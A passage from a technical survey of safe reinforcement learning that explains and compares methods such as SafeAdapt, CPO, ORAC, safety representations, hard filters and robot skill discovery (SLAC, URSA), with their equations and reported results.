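*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which an agent has a safe policy for a source task and has to learn a target task without becoming unsafe in the source task. The method, SafeAdapt, guarantees safety only in the source task.

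The developer provides a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The method then looks for a range around each policy network parameter so that every combination of values within these ranges gives a safe policy. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all the combinations at once and makes the ranges as wide as it can. When the agent learns the new task, it updates its parameters as usual and moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

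"Safe" here means that the most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. SafeAdapt verifies this by adding up the probabilities of the safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$. The unsafe actions then have a total probability below $1/(m+1)$, so none of them can be the most probable. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

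The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent always chooses its most probable action. An agent that samples actions from its policy, as agents usually do while learning, could still take the unsafe action in almost a quarter of its visits to such a state.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and in Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The agent learns two tasks in each environment, with the holes or apples in different places. The table compares SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to parameters that were important for the first task. The figures are averages over ten runs, measured after the agent has learned the second task.

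| Environment and method | Source task: states with a safe choice | Source task: safe episodes | Target task: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

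The first column counts only states in which an unsafe action is possible. After ordinary fine-tuning in Frozen Lake, the agent chose a safe action in 88% of these states, but only 10% of its episodes were safe, because a single unsafe action makes the whole episode unsafe. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the source task without reducing its final return on the target task. On larger lakes, up to 8 by 8 squares, the agent remained safe but did slightly worse on the target task.

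The method does not prevent the agent from falling into the new holes while it learns where they are. A return of 1.00 shows that the final policy avoids them, but Anisimov and colleagues do not report how often the agent fell in during training.

SafeAdapt would be more useful for pre-training if the hazards were the same in both tasks, as safe pre-training normally assumes. If the policy also received the same inputs in both, the certificate for the source task would apply to the target task too, and every policy during learning would be safe as long as it chose its most probable action. But the method requires a list of every dangerous state, so it cannot yet handle a robot with continuous sensor readings. In larger networks, its ranges may also become too narrow for learning because the bounds on the outputs become less precise.

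### Learning what people consider unsafe

All these methods require someone to supply a cost, a failure label, or a list of unsafe actions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) addresses the case where nobody has done so. The agent learns from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. These people may want different things, such as a fast or a slow ride, but they agree about what is dangerous.

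Lin and Brown write the reward behind a person's choices as a personal reward minus a shared penalty of $K$ for each unsafe step. If each recording has 50 steps and the personal reward is between $-1$ and 1 per step, the personal rewards of two recordings can differ by at most 100. If $K$ is greater than 100, everyone therefore prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will rank them the same way. The proof requires people to consider even one unsafe step worse than any inconvenience, but many real drivers accept some risk to save time.

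Adding this learned reward to the reward for the new task has two drawbacks. The result depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives each reward. The learned reward also reflects the users' personal tastes. In one of Lin and Brown's tests, people who wanted the robot to stand still contributed ten times as much data as people who wanted it to move fast. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour over unsafe behaviour, but it also favoured standing still. Adding it to the reward for a task that requires speed would slow the robot down.

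The method therefore learns skills from the comparisons, which supply the penalty for danger that reward-free skill objectives lack. Each skill reproduces the behaviour that some of the users prefer, so one may drive fast and another slowly, but all skills avoid what every user considers unsafe. For a new task, the agent trains a second policy that only chooses which skill to use, and this policy needs no cost signal.

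In Lin and Brown's simulations, agents trained only on the task reward severely violated the constraints. Lin and Brown's method reduced the costs substantially and did the tasks about as well as methods with access to the true costs. It also handled unequal amounts of data from different users much better than adding the rewards did.

Skills that are safe on their own can, however, be unsafe in combination. For example, driving fast may be safe on an open stretch and turning tightly may be safe at low speed, but switching from fast driving to a tight turn at full speed could cause a crash. Lin and Brown could check for such problems because their simulators contain a true cost function. A developer who relies on preferences because no one can specify the cost would need another way to check whether the finished agent is safe, such as asking people to judge recordings of it performing the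 new task.

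## Simulation experiments: safe learning without a pre-trained policy

A developer who knows the task from the start may not need to pre-train a policy. The agent can instead learn on the task itself, from rewards and costs together. This avoids mistakes during pre-training, but the agent then makes all its early mistakes on the task. The methods below try to make those mistakes rarer.

### Constrained policy optimization

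SAC-Lagrangian raises its safety weight only after a policy has exceeded the cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy within the limit during training. CPO predicts a new policy's cost before running it and looks for an update whose predicted cost is within the limit.

The prediction starts from an exact identity. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy, the discounted cost of a new policy $\pi$ differs from that of $\pi_k$ by

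$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\left[A^c(s,a)\right],$$

where $A^c$ is the cost advantage under the current policy. The average is over the states that the new policy visits, which nobody knows before running it. CPO uses the states that the current policy visited instead. This works if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO also limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them to a small value $\delta$, the size of the trust region.

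The resulting problem is still too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, it solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta .$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ give the rates at which the return and the cost change with each parameter, and the matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour.

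Suppose the policy has only one parameter, the robot's speed, and the trust region allows it to change by at most 0.5 metres per second. The cost limit is 25, the current cost is 22, and each extra metre per second adds 10 to the cost. Driving faster earns more reward, so CPO raises the speed by 0.3 metres per second, which brings the predicted cost to 25.

If the current cost were 35, the robot would have to slow down by a full metre per second, and no step inside the trust region would be enough. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows:

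$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\ H^{-1}b .$$

In the example, the robot slows by 0.5 metres per second, and the predicted cost falls to 30. The next update can lower it to 25. After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed policy against its estimates and shortens the step if necessary.

CPO recalculates the weight it gives to safety costs at every update, so a dangerous start does not keep that weight too high for long.

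### How much CPO guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound applies when the problem is solved exactly, without the linear approximation, and the values for the costs and advantages are exact.

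Even then, the bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is 140, but if no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that stays strictly within the limit if the first policy does, but they do not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

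Estimation errors weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 and the agent runs 20 episodes per update. The average then has a standard error of 6.7, so a policy with a true average cost of 30 could easily appear to meet a limit of 25. CPO tends to push the cost up to the limit when cost and reward conflict, which leaves no margin for such errors. The learned predictions of future cost and the linear approximations add further errors.

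To create a margin, Achiam and colleagues add the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost of each step. The prediction comes from a model that the agent updates throughout training. With this added term, the agent also gets some warning before it reaches an unsafe state.

The experiments tested CPO with a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task, the agent earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. In the other, which left out the humanoid, the agent had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly at the limit with the point. A competing method with a safety weight and the same kind of trust region usually ended with a safe policy, but its cost rose well above the limit while the four-legged robot was learning to run. Starting the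 weight at 1,000 kept the point safe but sharply reduced its return. Fixed penalties did worse, as the four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn rewards with a penalty of 5.

These results are the best case for CPO. It adjusts to the limit quickly, needs no tuned penalty and gives up little return. But the costs in most plots include the surcharge, and the curves are averages over five or ten runs. CPO also did not stay within the limit when Yang and colleagues compared it with a guide in Safety Gym, where layouts change and the agent receives dozens of sensor readings.

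### Optimistic exploration

An agent that avoids cost too strongly can also fail, by never finding the safe route to its goal. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes. The short route passes a place where a guard is sometimes present, and costs 2 without the guard and 20 with him. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, so an agent that limits only the average cost takes it. An agent that limits the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes should take the long route.

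WCSAC, an earlier algorithm with this stricter constraint, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the cost of the long route and then avoided it, so it didn't collect the data that would have corrected the estimate. Their algorithm, ORAC, trains its policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a second policy that explores more.

ORAC trains two reward critics and several cost critics. Where the critics disagree, it assumes that the truth is favourable. Its optimistic reward is the critics' average plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

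$$\hat{Q}_r(s,a) = \mu_r(s,a) + \beta_r\,\sigma_r(s,a) .$$

Each cost critic predicts the distribution of future costs as a list of quantiles. For each quantile $q$, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their mean prediction, giving $\mu_q - \beta_c\sigma_q$. It then averages these values over the worst part of the distribution to get an optimistic cost $\hat{Q}_c(s,a)$. The agent thus still accounts for the worst outcomes, but is more willing to try actions whose costs are uncertain.

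At every step, ORAC shifts the policy's average action in the direction that increases

$$\hat{Q}_r(s,a) - \bar{\omega}\,\hat{Q}_c(s,a), \qquad \bar{\omega} = \max\left(0,\ \omega - (d - \hat{Q}_c(s,a))\right),$$

where $\omega$ is the safety weight. With $\omega = 3$ and a limit of 10, an optimistic cost of 8 lowers the weight to 1, and an optimistic cost of 12 raises it to 5. The shift is large at first and shrinks to zero by the end of training.

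In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the guard was present 15% of the time and in eight when he was present 10% of the time. WCSAC found it in six and three runs, respectively. McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward along the long route for all the methods to make it easier to discover.

The next experiments used two Safety-Gymnasium environments with a cost limit of 10 and episodes of 400 steps. The table gives averages over ten runs for agents that had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes within the limit. SAC-Lagrangian limits only the average cost over all episodes.

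| Environment and method | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| PointGoal1, WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| PointGoal1, ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1, SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| PointButton1, WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| PointButton1, ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Both risk-averse methods were much safer than SAC-Lagrangian and had only slightly lower returns. The evidence that ORAC is better than WCSAC is weaker. In PointGoal1, ORAC's return was 0.4 higher, but the standard deviation across its runs was 1.2. In PointButton1, only ORAC met the cost limit, but the difference in cost was again smaller than the spread between runs. When the constraint applied to the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC had somewhat higher returns in both environments, but neither method met the limit in PointButton1.

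A third test used CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent had to keep a building comfortable for a month while drawing little power from the grid, and to store energy for occasional power cuts. The cost limit of 720 allowed a deviation of one degree at each of the month's 720 steps. ORAC's return was $-1{,}299$, 8% better than WCSAC's $-1{,}418$. Both kept the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes within the limit, at about 700. SAC-Lagrangian had a far better return, $-606$, but even its average cost over all episodes exceeded the limit. During power cuts, the building was outside the comfortable range 65% of the time with ORAC, 70% with WCSAC and 73% with SAC-Lagrangian.

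These figures all describe policies after training. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. It is optimistic about cost, whereas SWEET and ActSafe are pessimistic about cost in order to stay safe while learning. ORAC is best suited to cases where a cautious agent would get stuck and mistakes during training are acceptable.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to keep the optimism while limiting its cost. Their algorithm, COX-Q, shifts its actions towards higher reward only as far as it can while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and a full shift would add 4, the agent makes half the shift. If the predicted cost already exceeds the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the shift that would increase cost or reduce reward. It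 also shortens all shifts if recent costs have been too high. They report controlled costs during data collection in navigation and driving tasks, but warn that the method depends on accurate cost predictions. The agent lacks these early in training, which is when a pre-trained guide is most useful.

### Adding the distance from danger to the input

*Safety representations* give the agent more information without changing the learning algorithm or the constraint. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, motivate them with the example of an island surrounded by water. An ordinary agent that fell into the water a few times early in training came to expect a bad outcome everywhere, and got stuck moving back and forth between a few squares near its start. An agent that also received its distance from the nearest water learned which squares were risky,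 explored the rest and reached the goal.

This distance is usually unavailable, so their method, SRPL, learns to predict it. After each episode, SRPL labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state. If the robot enters a hazard at step 100, the state at step 97 gets the label 3. A neural network learns to predict these labels. For each state, it outputs a probability for each range of steps, such as 1 to 4 or 5 to 8, up to a horizon of 80 steps in Safety Gym. The agent's policy and critics receive these probabilities along with its sensor readings.

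Unlike a safety critic, SRPL never blocks an action. It also learns from episodes from many recent policies, so its prediction describes the state more than the current policy. In Mani and colleagues' tests, giving CPO a single number for the current policy's chance of failure did not help, presumably because CPO's cost critic already contained that information.

The predictor was added to four algorithms that learn from new episodes, including CPO, and tested in four environments. In one environment, a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, and in another, a car had to drive through traffic. The table shows the results for CPO, averaged over five runs. The violations listed are those that occurred during training.

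| Environment | Performance: CPO → with predictor | Violations: CPO → with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Hand with pen | return 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 drops |
| Driving | success rate 9% → 47% | total cost 2,715 → 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 | return 6.3 → 11.6 | 16.1 → 14.9 per 1,000 steps |
| PointButton1 | return 0.9 → 2.2 | 16.4 → 15.3 per 1,000 steps |

The predictor improved both averages in all 16 combinations of algorithm and environment, although many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The hand dropped the pen 28% less often, and the car's total cost fell by 26%. In Safety Gym, the predictor mainly improved return. The limit there was 10 violations per 1,000-step episode. CPO's violations in PointGoal1 fell by only 7%, which removed a fifth of the excess over the limit. Even the lowest rate of any method, 10.4 in PointButton1, was slightly above the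 limit. So the predictor made learning more efficient and somewhat safer, but training was still not safe.

The predictor can also carry over between tasks. Mani and colleagues trained one in PointButton1 and used it in PointGoal1. When they kept training it there, the agent met the cost limit sooner than with a new predictor and performed about as well in the end. When they froze it, the agent still learned faster than plain CPO, but its final performance was lower than with a new predictor because the two tasks have different hazards. Training the predictor requires only costs, so a developer could also train one during reward-free exploration, though Mani and colleagues did not try this.

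A weakness of the method is that it can miss danger that is distant but already unavoidable. The paper's example is the start of a long single track that leads to an unsafe place. The predictor would call this state safe because the unsafe place is many steps away.

### Hard filters

CPO, ORAC and SRPL all have to experience costs in order to learn about them. A *hard filter* needs no such experience, because someone writes down beforehand which actions are forbidden. In Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, the rule is a function $g(s,a)$ that is 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The policy may propose anything. If the proposal is forbidden, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted action,

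$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a':\ g(s,a')=1}\ \lVert a' - a\rVert^2 .$$

For example, if the policy outputs 80% throttle and the rule allows at most 20% this close to a hazard, the robot applies 20%.

The filter also has to affect what the agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the actions the policy would take next. If the filter blocks some of these actions, the agent never observes their results and can greatly overestimate their value. Cai and colleagues therefore calculate the value from permitted actions only. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, repeating this calculation converges to the best values achievable under the rule.

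The hard part is writing the rule, which must forbid any action after which the robot would be moving too fast to stop before reaching a hazard. Forbidding only entry into the hazard is not enough, because at the last moment the robot may be unable to stop. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. The designer has to know where the hazards are, how strongly the robot brakes, how long its controls take to respond and, if obstacles move, the maximum speed at which they can approach. Cai and colleagues assume that every state has at least one permitted action. This assumption fails if the robot enters a state where a collision is unavoidable.

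If the rule is correct, a filter protects better than any other method here, because it checks every action from the first step. It can also let the policy explore everything the rule permits, instead of steering it away from whole areas.

In the experiments, the agent played Atari video games and also learned from recorded games, so it did not learn from scratch. In Seaquest, the median time before the first violation was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the best competing method, which used a learned classifier to block actions. Some violations still occurred despite Guardian's filter, and it is hard to tell what its rules missed because Cai and colleagues do not print them. Guardian also scored higher than the competing methods in all five games of one comparison. In BankHeist, it scored 1,346, compared with 937 with the classifier and 473 without any filter.

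Another test kept the filter but calculated values in the usual way, including forbidden actions. The agent remained about as safe, but its performance collapsed halfway through training. A developer who adds a filter to an existing algorithm may therefore have to change the algorithm too.

### The families compared

The table sets these methods beside the ones that prepare something in advance. "Task known" refers to the moment when training begins.

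| Family | Needed beforehand | Task known? | Where violations occur | Guarantee | Reusable preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free guide (CEM, SaGui) | Simulator or laboratory with the same costs | No | Mostly in pre-training | A safe guide stays safe on average if the environments match | Yes, while costs stay the same |
| Reward-free exploration from a baseline (SWEET) | Safe baseline with a known margin, all costs | No | Within the limit | Every policy safe in expectation, with high probability | Yes, the learned model |
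| Safety critic (SQRL) | Practice task with many failures | A related one | In practice, fewer on the task | Low risk if the critic is exactly right | Yes, for similar tasks |
| Fallback policy (SOOPER) | Safe policy, so far one trained for the task | Yes | In making the baseline, then within the limit | Safe in expectation if the model's error bounds hold | Untested on other tasks |
| CPO | For the guarantee, a first policy within the limit | Yes | On the task | Near the limit after each update, with exact estimates | None made |
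| ORAC | Cost signal | Yes | On the task | None during training | None made |
| Safety representations (SRPL) | Cost signal | Yes | On the task | None | The predictor, partly |
| Hard filter (Guardian) | Correct rule for every state | Not for the rule | Where the rule is wrong | No forbidden action | Yes, the rule |

CPO, ORAC and SRPL can start with little more than a cost signal, which is their main practical advantage, but the agent then learns by committing violations on the task. With a reward-free guide, most of these violations occur in an earlier phase.

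Several of these methods could work together. For instance, CPO could train the student while a guide takes over in emergencies and a filter blocks the few actions whose effects the designer knows.

### When pre-training pays for itself

Yang and colleagues don't count the violations that occur while the guide is being trained, and including them can reverse the ranking. If pre-training causes $P$ violations and the guide then prevents $S$ violations per task, it takes $P/S$ tasks for the guide to prevent as many violations as its training caused.

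The following numbers are invented. Pre-training causes 60,000 violations. On each later task, a student with a guide commits 500 violations and an agent that learns from scratch commits 8,000. The guide therefore prevents 7,500 violations per task, which offsets the violations from pre-training after $60{,}000/7{,}500 = 8$ tasks.

| Tasks learned | Total violations with a guide | Total violations from scratch |
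|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,500 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 20 | 70,000 | 160,000 |

The guide is 16 times better from the first task if only violations on the tasks count. If all violations count equally, it is more than seven times worse after one task but better after twenty.

The break-even point also depends on the method the guide is compared with. Against a better method that commits only 2,000 violations per task, the guide saves 1,500 per task and needs 40 tasks to break even. An agent that carries something over between tasks, as SRPL can with its predictor, may improve further with each task.

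A developer may want to give violations in a simulator less weight. If each counts for a hundredth of a real violation, the 60,000 violations count as 600, and the guide prevents that many during the first task. If pre-training has to take place on a real robot among people, the violations count in full.

The guide may break even on training steps at a different point than on violations. If it needed 20 tasks to save as many steps as its pre-training took, then between the eighth task and the twentieth it would have reduced total violations but not yet total training steps.

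The formula leaves out the option of training CPO on the task in the simulator, where its violations are as harmless as the guide's. This is possible if the task is known while the simulator is still available. The resulting policy may still need to adapt to the real world, but it will already have been trained to reach the goal. A reward-free guide has a clear advantage over this plan only if the task is unknown at that stage or there are too many tasks to simulate each one.

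### The missing comparison

Yang and colleagues compared CPO with a reward-free guide on the same tasks, but apparently no study has compared ORAC, safety representations (SRPL) or Guardian with such a guide on the same tasks. McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC with SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, Mani and colleagues compared SRPL with the algorithms it extends, and Cai and colleagues compared Guardian with other filters and with a cost penalty.

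The published results also cannot be combined, because the experiments used different environments. McCarthy and colleagues ran PointGoal1 with 400 steps per episode and a coarser simulation, and their agents earned returns of about 34. In Mani and colleagues' version, the best return in the main comparison was about 12. Yang and colleagues used custom environments. A fair test would give all the methods the same environments and cost limits, and report the violations from pre-training next to those on the task.

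## Robot experiments: skills learned without task rewards

Apart from SOOPER's race car, every agent described so far has acted only in simulation. Four groups have tested larger robots that learned with no task reward, or with only a general reward for walking. Each robot had a policy with many skills instead of a single exploration policy, and a developer or a second policy could later choose among the skills.

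*Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) each trained a policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a robot. In *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025), the robot learned its skills in simulation and its tasks in the real world. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presented URSA, which can learn on the robot from the start without a simulator.

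| Method | Robot | Learned in simulation | Learned on the robot | Tests on the robot | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Skill Discovery | ANYmal, four legs | All skills | Nothing | Two targets in a row | Not counted |
| SLAC | Tiago, two arms on a wheeled base | All skills | Four tasks, 50 minutes each | 10 trials per task | 5 while learning |
| URSA | Unitree A1, four legs | Nothing | All skills, in 5 hours | 5 damage scenarios, 2 runs | Not counted |
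| BFM-Zero | Unitree G1, humanoid | All skills | Nothing | 6 measured motions and many demonstrations | Not counted |

### Rewarding skills that an observer can recognize

Skill discovery usually maximizes the mutual information between the code $w$ that selects a skill and the states the robot reaches, $I(s;w) = H(w) - H(w\mid s)$. The first term is fixed if the developer always draws codes from the same distribution. Computing the second term requires the true probability of each code given the state, which is unknown.

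The standard solution is to train a second network, the *discriminator*, to guess the code from the state. If $q(w\mid s)$ is the probability that it gives to code $w$, then

$$I(s;w) \ \ge\ H(w) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(w\mid s)\right] .$$

The two sides are equal if the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right. Training raises the right-hand side by repeating four steps.

1. The agent draws a code at random and runs its policy with that code.
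2. The discriminator learns to guess the code from the states that the robot visited.
3. The policy receives the intrinsic reward $\ln q(w\mid s) - \ln p(w)$ for each state, where $p(w)$ is the probability of drawing the code.
4. The agent improves its policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

With eight equally likely codes, the reward is zero if the discriminator gives every code the same probability and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ if it gives the right code probability 1. Training is therefore cooperative, since both the policy and the discriminator do better when the skills are easy to tell apart.

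Mutual information can also be written as $H(s) - H(s\mid w)$, which is high when the skills together reach many different states but each skill keeps to its own. Maximizing it can therefore reward accidents. A discriminator can easily tell a four-legged robot lying on its left side, its right side or its back from one that is walking, and can tell the three positions from each other. A set of skills that includes all three can therefore have higher mutual information than one that only walks. An arm that presses hard against a table is equally easy to recognize. Hu and colleagues warn that training a robot on such an objective alone ignores safety and could damage the robot irreversibly.

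### A distance condition for a walking robot

As Liu and Abbeel objected, skills can be easy to tell apart even if the robot hardly moves. Atanassov and colleagues solve this with an encoder $\phi$ that maps each state to a point in a plane. A code is an arrow in the same plane, up to 50 units long. Over an episode from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, the point should move by the length and direction of the arrow:

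$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)) - w\rVert^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert \le \lVert s_T-s_0\rVert .$$

The condition prevents the encoder from mapping a small change in the robot's state, such as a twitch of one leg, to a large change in its output. For the output to move 50 units, the robot's state has to change by at least 50 units, which in practice makes the robot travel.

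This condition is the "constraint" in the method's name, and it is unrelated to safety. The agent enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, as CEM does with its cost limit, but it restricts the representation rather than the robot. It requires a minimum amount of movement and sets no maximum, so violent movement would easily satisfy it.

Matching the length of the arrow does help with control, however. Two earlier methods, LSD and METRA, reward the robot for moving as far as possible in the arrow's direction, much like HILP's intrinsic reward, so almost all their skills are fast. With the new objective, short arrows produce slow skills. In a simulated test, a robot trained with METRA overshot its target several times and then fell over, while one trained with the new objective slowed down and stopped at the target.

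Added rewards and penalties protect the robot against falls and rough movement. The penalties apply to collisions of the body, thighs and shanks, excessive joint speeds, tilting, and a body height far from 0.6 metres. Smaller penalties discourage abrupt actions and high energy use.

Atanassov and colleagues also trained simulated robots without these terms. With only the intrinsic reward, the robot fell over and rolled around a little. Falling made its behavior recognizable, but they think the robot also got stuck there because ANYmal has great difficulty getting up again. Ending the episode whenever the body touched the ground was enough for the robot to learn to walk. Their intrinsic reward is always positive, so a robot that ends its episode early loses the remaining reward, which works like a penalty for falling. Adding a reward for avoiding hip and shank contact improved the walking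 further, but the robot was still much less stable than with the full set of terms.

To send the real robot to a target, the researchers compute the arrow from its current point to the target's point and update it at every step. As the robot approaches, the arrow gets shorter and the robot slows down. The ANYmal reached two targets in succession and stopped at each, without any training on the physical robot. The paper does not give the number of attempts or falls. According to its main text, the added terms are necessary only for smoother and more attractive movement, but according to its appendix, they are necessary for deployment on hardware. The appendix is probably closer to the truth, but the researchers made the comparison without these terms only in simulation.

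### SLAC: choosing among skills on a real robot

Hu and colleagues wanted a Tiago robot to learn tasks that are hard to simulate, such as wiping marker off a whiteboard with a sponge. They built two rough simulations, one with a whiteboard and one with a table, each in under 20 minutes. Neither included the tasks the robot would later learn or their rewards. The robot practised skills in these simulations for 10 million steps.

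A SLAC code has several parts, and each part should control one feature $s^i$ of the situation, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. The objective is

$$\sum_i \left[\,I(s^i;w^i) - \lambda\, I(s^{\neg i};w^i)\,\right],$$

where $s^{\neg i}$ stands for all the other features. The second term penalizes side effects, for example if the part of the code that turns the camera also moves the base. Hu and colleagues recommend a small $\lambda$, such as 0.1, because some side effects are unavoidable. With five parts and four values for each, the code can select 1,024 skills. In the robot experiments, the researchers also set some of the target values by hand to focus the exploration, so the skills were not purely the agent's own discovery.

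To make the skills safe, they add a second reward at every step:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.1\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 - 0.2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}} - 0.05\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{force}} .$$

It penalizes large actions, sudden changes from the previous action $a_{\text{prev}}$, collisions, and excessive force on the robot. The weights are the same in both environments.

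A fixed penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. If colliding raises the discriminator's probability for one part of the code from 80% to 98%, the intrinsic reward rises by $\ln(0.98/0.80) \approx 0.20$, which cancels the penalty for the collision. A skill that bumps into the table could therefore remain after training if the bump made the skill much easier to recognize.

On the real robot, the skills stay fixed. A new task policy takes the camera image as input and picks a code, which the skill policy turns into movements of the base, head and arms for the next 50 steps, or five seconds. The task policy therefore makes only 600 choices in 50 minutes of learning. It can't command the joints directly, so it explores by combining movements already learned under the penalties.

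To learn from so few choices, the agent trains a separate critic for each term in the task reward. Each critic receives only the parts of the code that affect its term. For example, the critic for looking at the marker may not receive the part that moves the base. Each task reward also penalizes collisions and large contact forces, which further encourages careful behavior during learning.

The table compares SLAC with three other methods. SERL learned each task on the robot from scratch and controlled the joints directly. Sim2Real learned the task only in simulation. RLPD used data from a simulation of the task and then continued learning on the robot. Each cell gives the number of successes in 10 trials after training, followed by the number of unsafe events during 50 minutes of learning on the robot.

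| Task | SLAC | SERL | Sim2Real | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whiteboard | 9; 1 unsafe | 0; 8 unsafe | 2 | 4; 34 unsafe |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8; 4 unsafe | 0; 22 unsafe | 2 | 2; 37 unsafe |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9; 0 unsafe | 0; 6 unsafe | 4 | 3; 26 unsafe |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7; 0 unsafe | 0; 9 unsafe | 0 | 0; 33 unsafe |

Over the four tasks, SLAC had 5 unsafe events, SERL had 45 and RLPD had 130. SLAC averaged one event every 40 minutes, and RLPD one every minute and a half. This is the strongest evidence from a real robot that skills learned in advance can make learning a task safer. RLPD had nearly three times as many events as SERL, which learned from scratch. This agrees with the Safety Gym result that starting from pre-trained knowledge of a policy does not make an agent safe. RLPD may have had more events because its robot had learned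 to approach the objects and so touched things more often, but Hu and colleagues do not investigate this.

Four of SLAC's five events happened in the task with the obstacle, which was missing from the simulation. The simulator's penalties therefore could not train the skill policy to avoid it, and the skill policy had no input that showed where it was. Only the task policy had that input, so it had to learn to choose skills that kept the robot away from the obstacle.

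The experiment does not show whether SLAC's safety came from the penalties, the restricted choice of skills, the separate critics or some combination of these. Comparisons of versions with and without several of these parts measured how fast the agent learned, not how often it was unsafe. Skills trained without the safety reward were not tested on the robot, which is understandable given the risk.

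### URSA: a cost constraint for every skill

URSA trains directly on the real robot, so falls during training happen on the hardware rather than in a simulator. It needs less experience than most methods because the agent learns a model of the robot's behaviour and trains on short, 15-step episodes predicted by that model while the real robot keeps collecting data.

Grillotti and colleagues define a skill by the robot's average behaviour. If the features $f(s,a)$ record which feet are on the ground, the code $(0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3)$ specifies a limp in which two feet each touch the ground 80% of the time and the other two 30%. In the main experiment, a neural network compressed the joint angles and body height into two numbers, which were used as the features.

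For every skill $w$, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ V(s,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert(1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,w) - w\rVert \le \delta, \qquad C(s,w) \le 0 .$$

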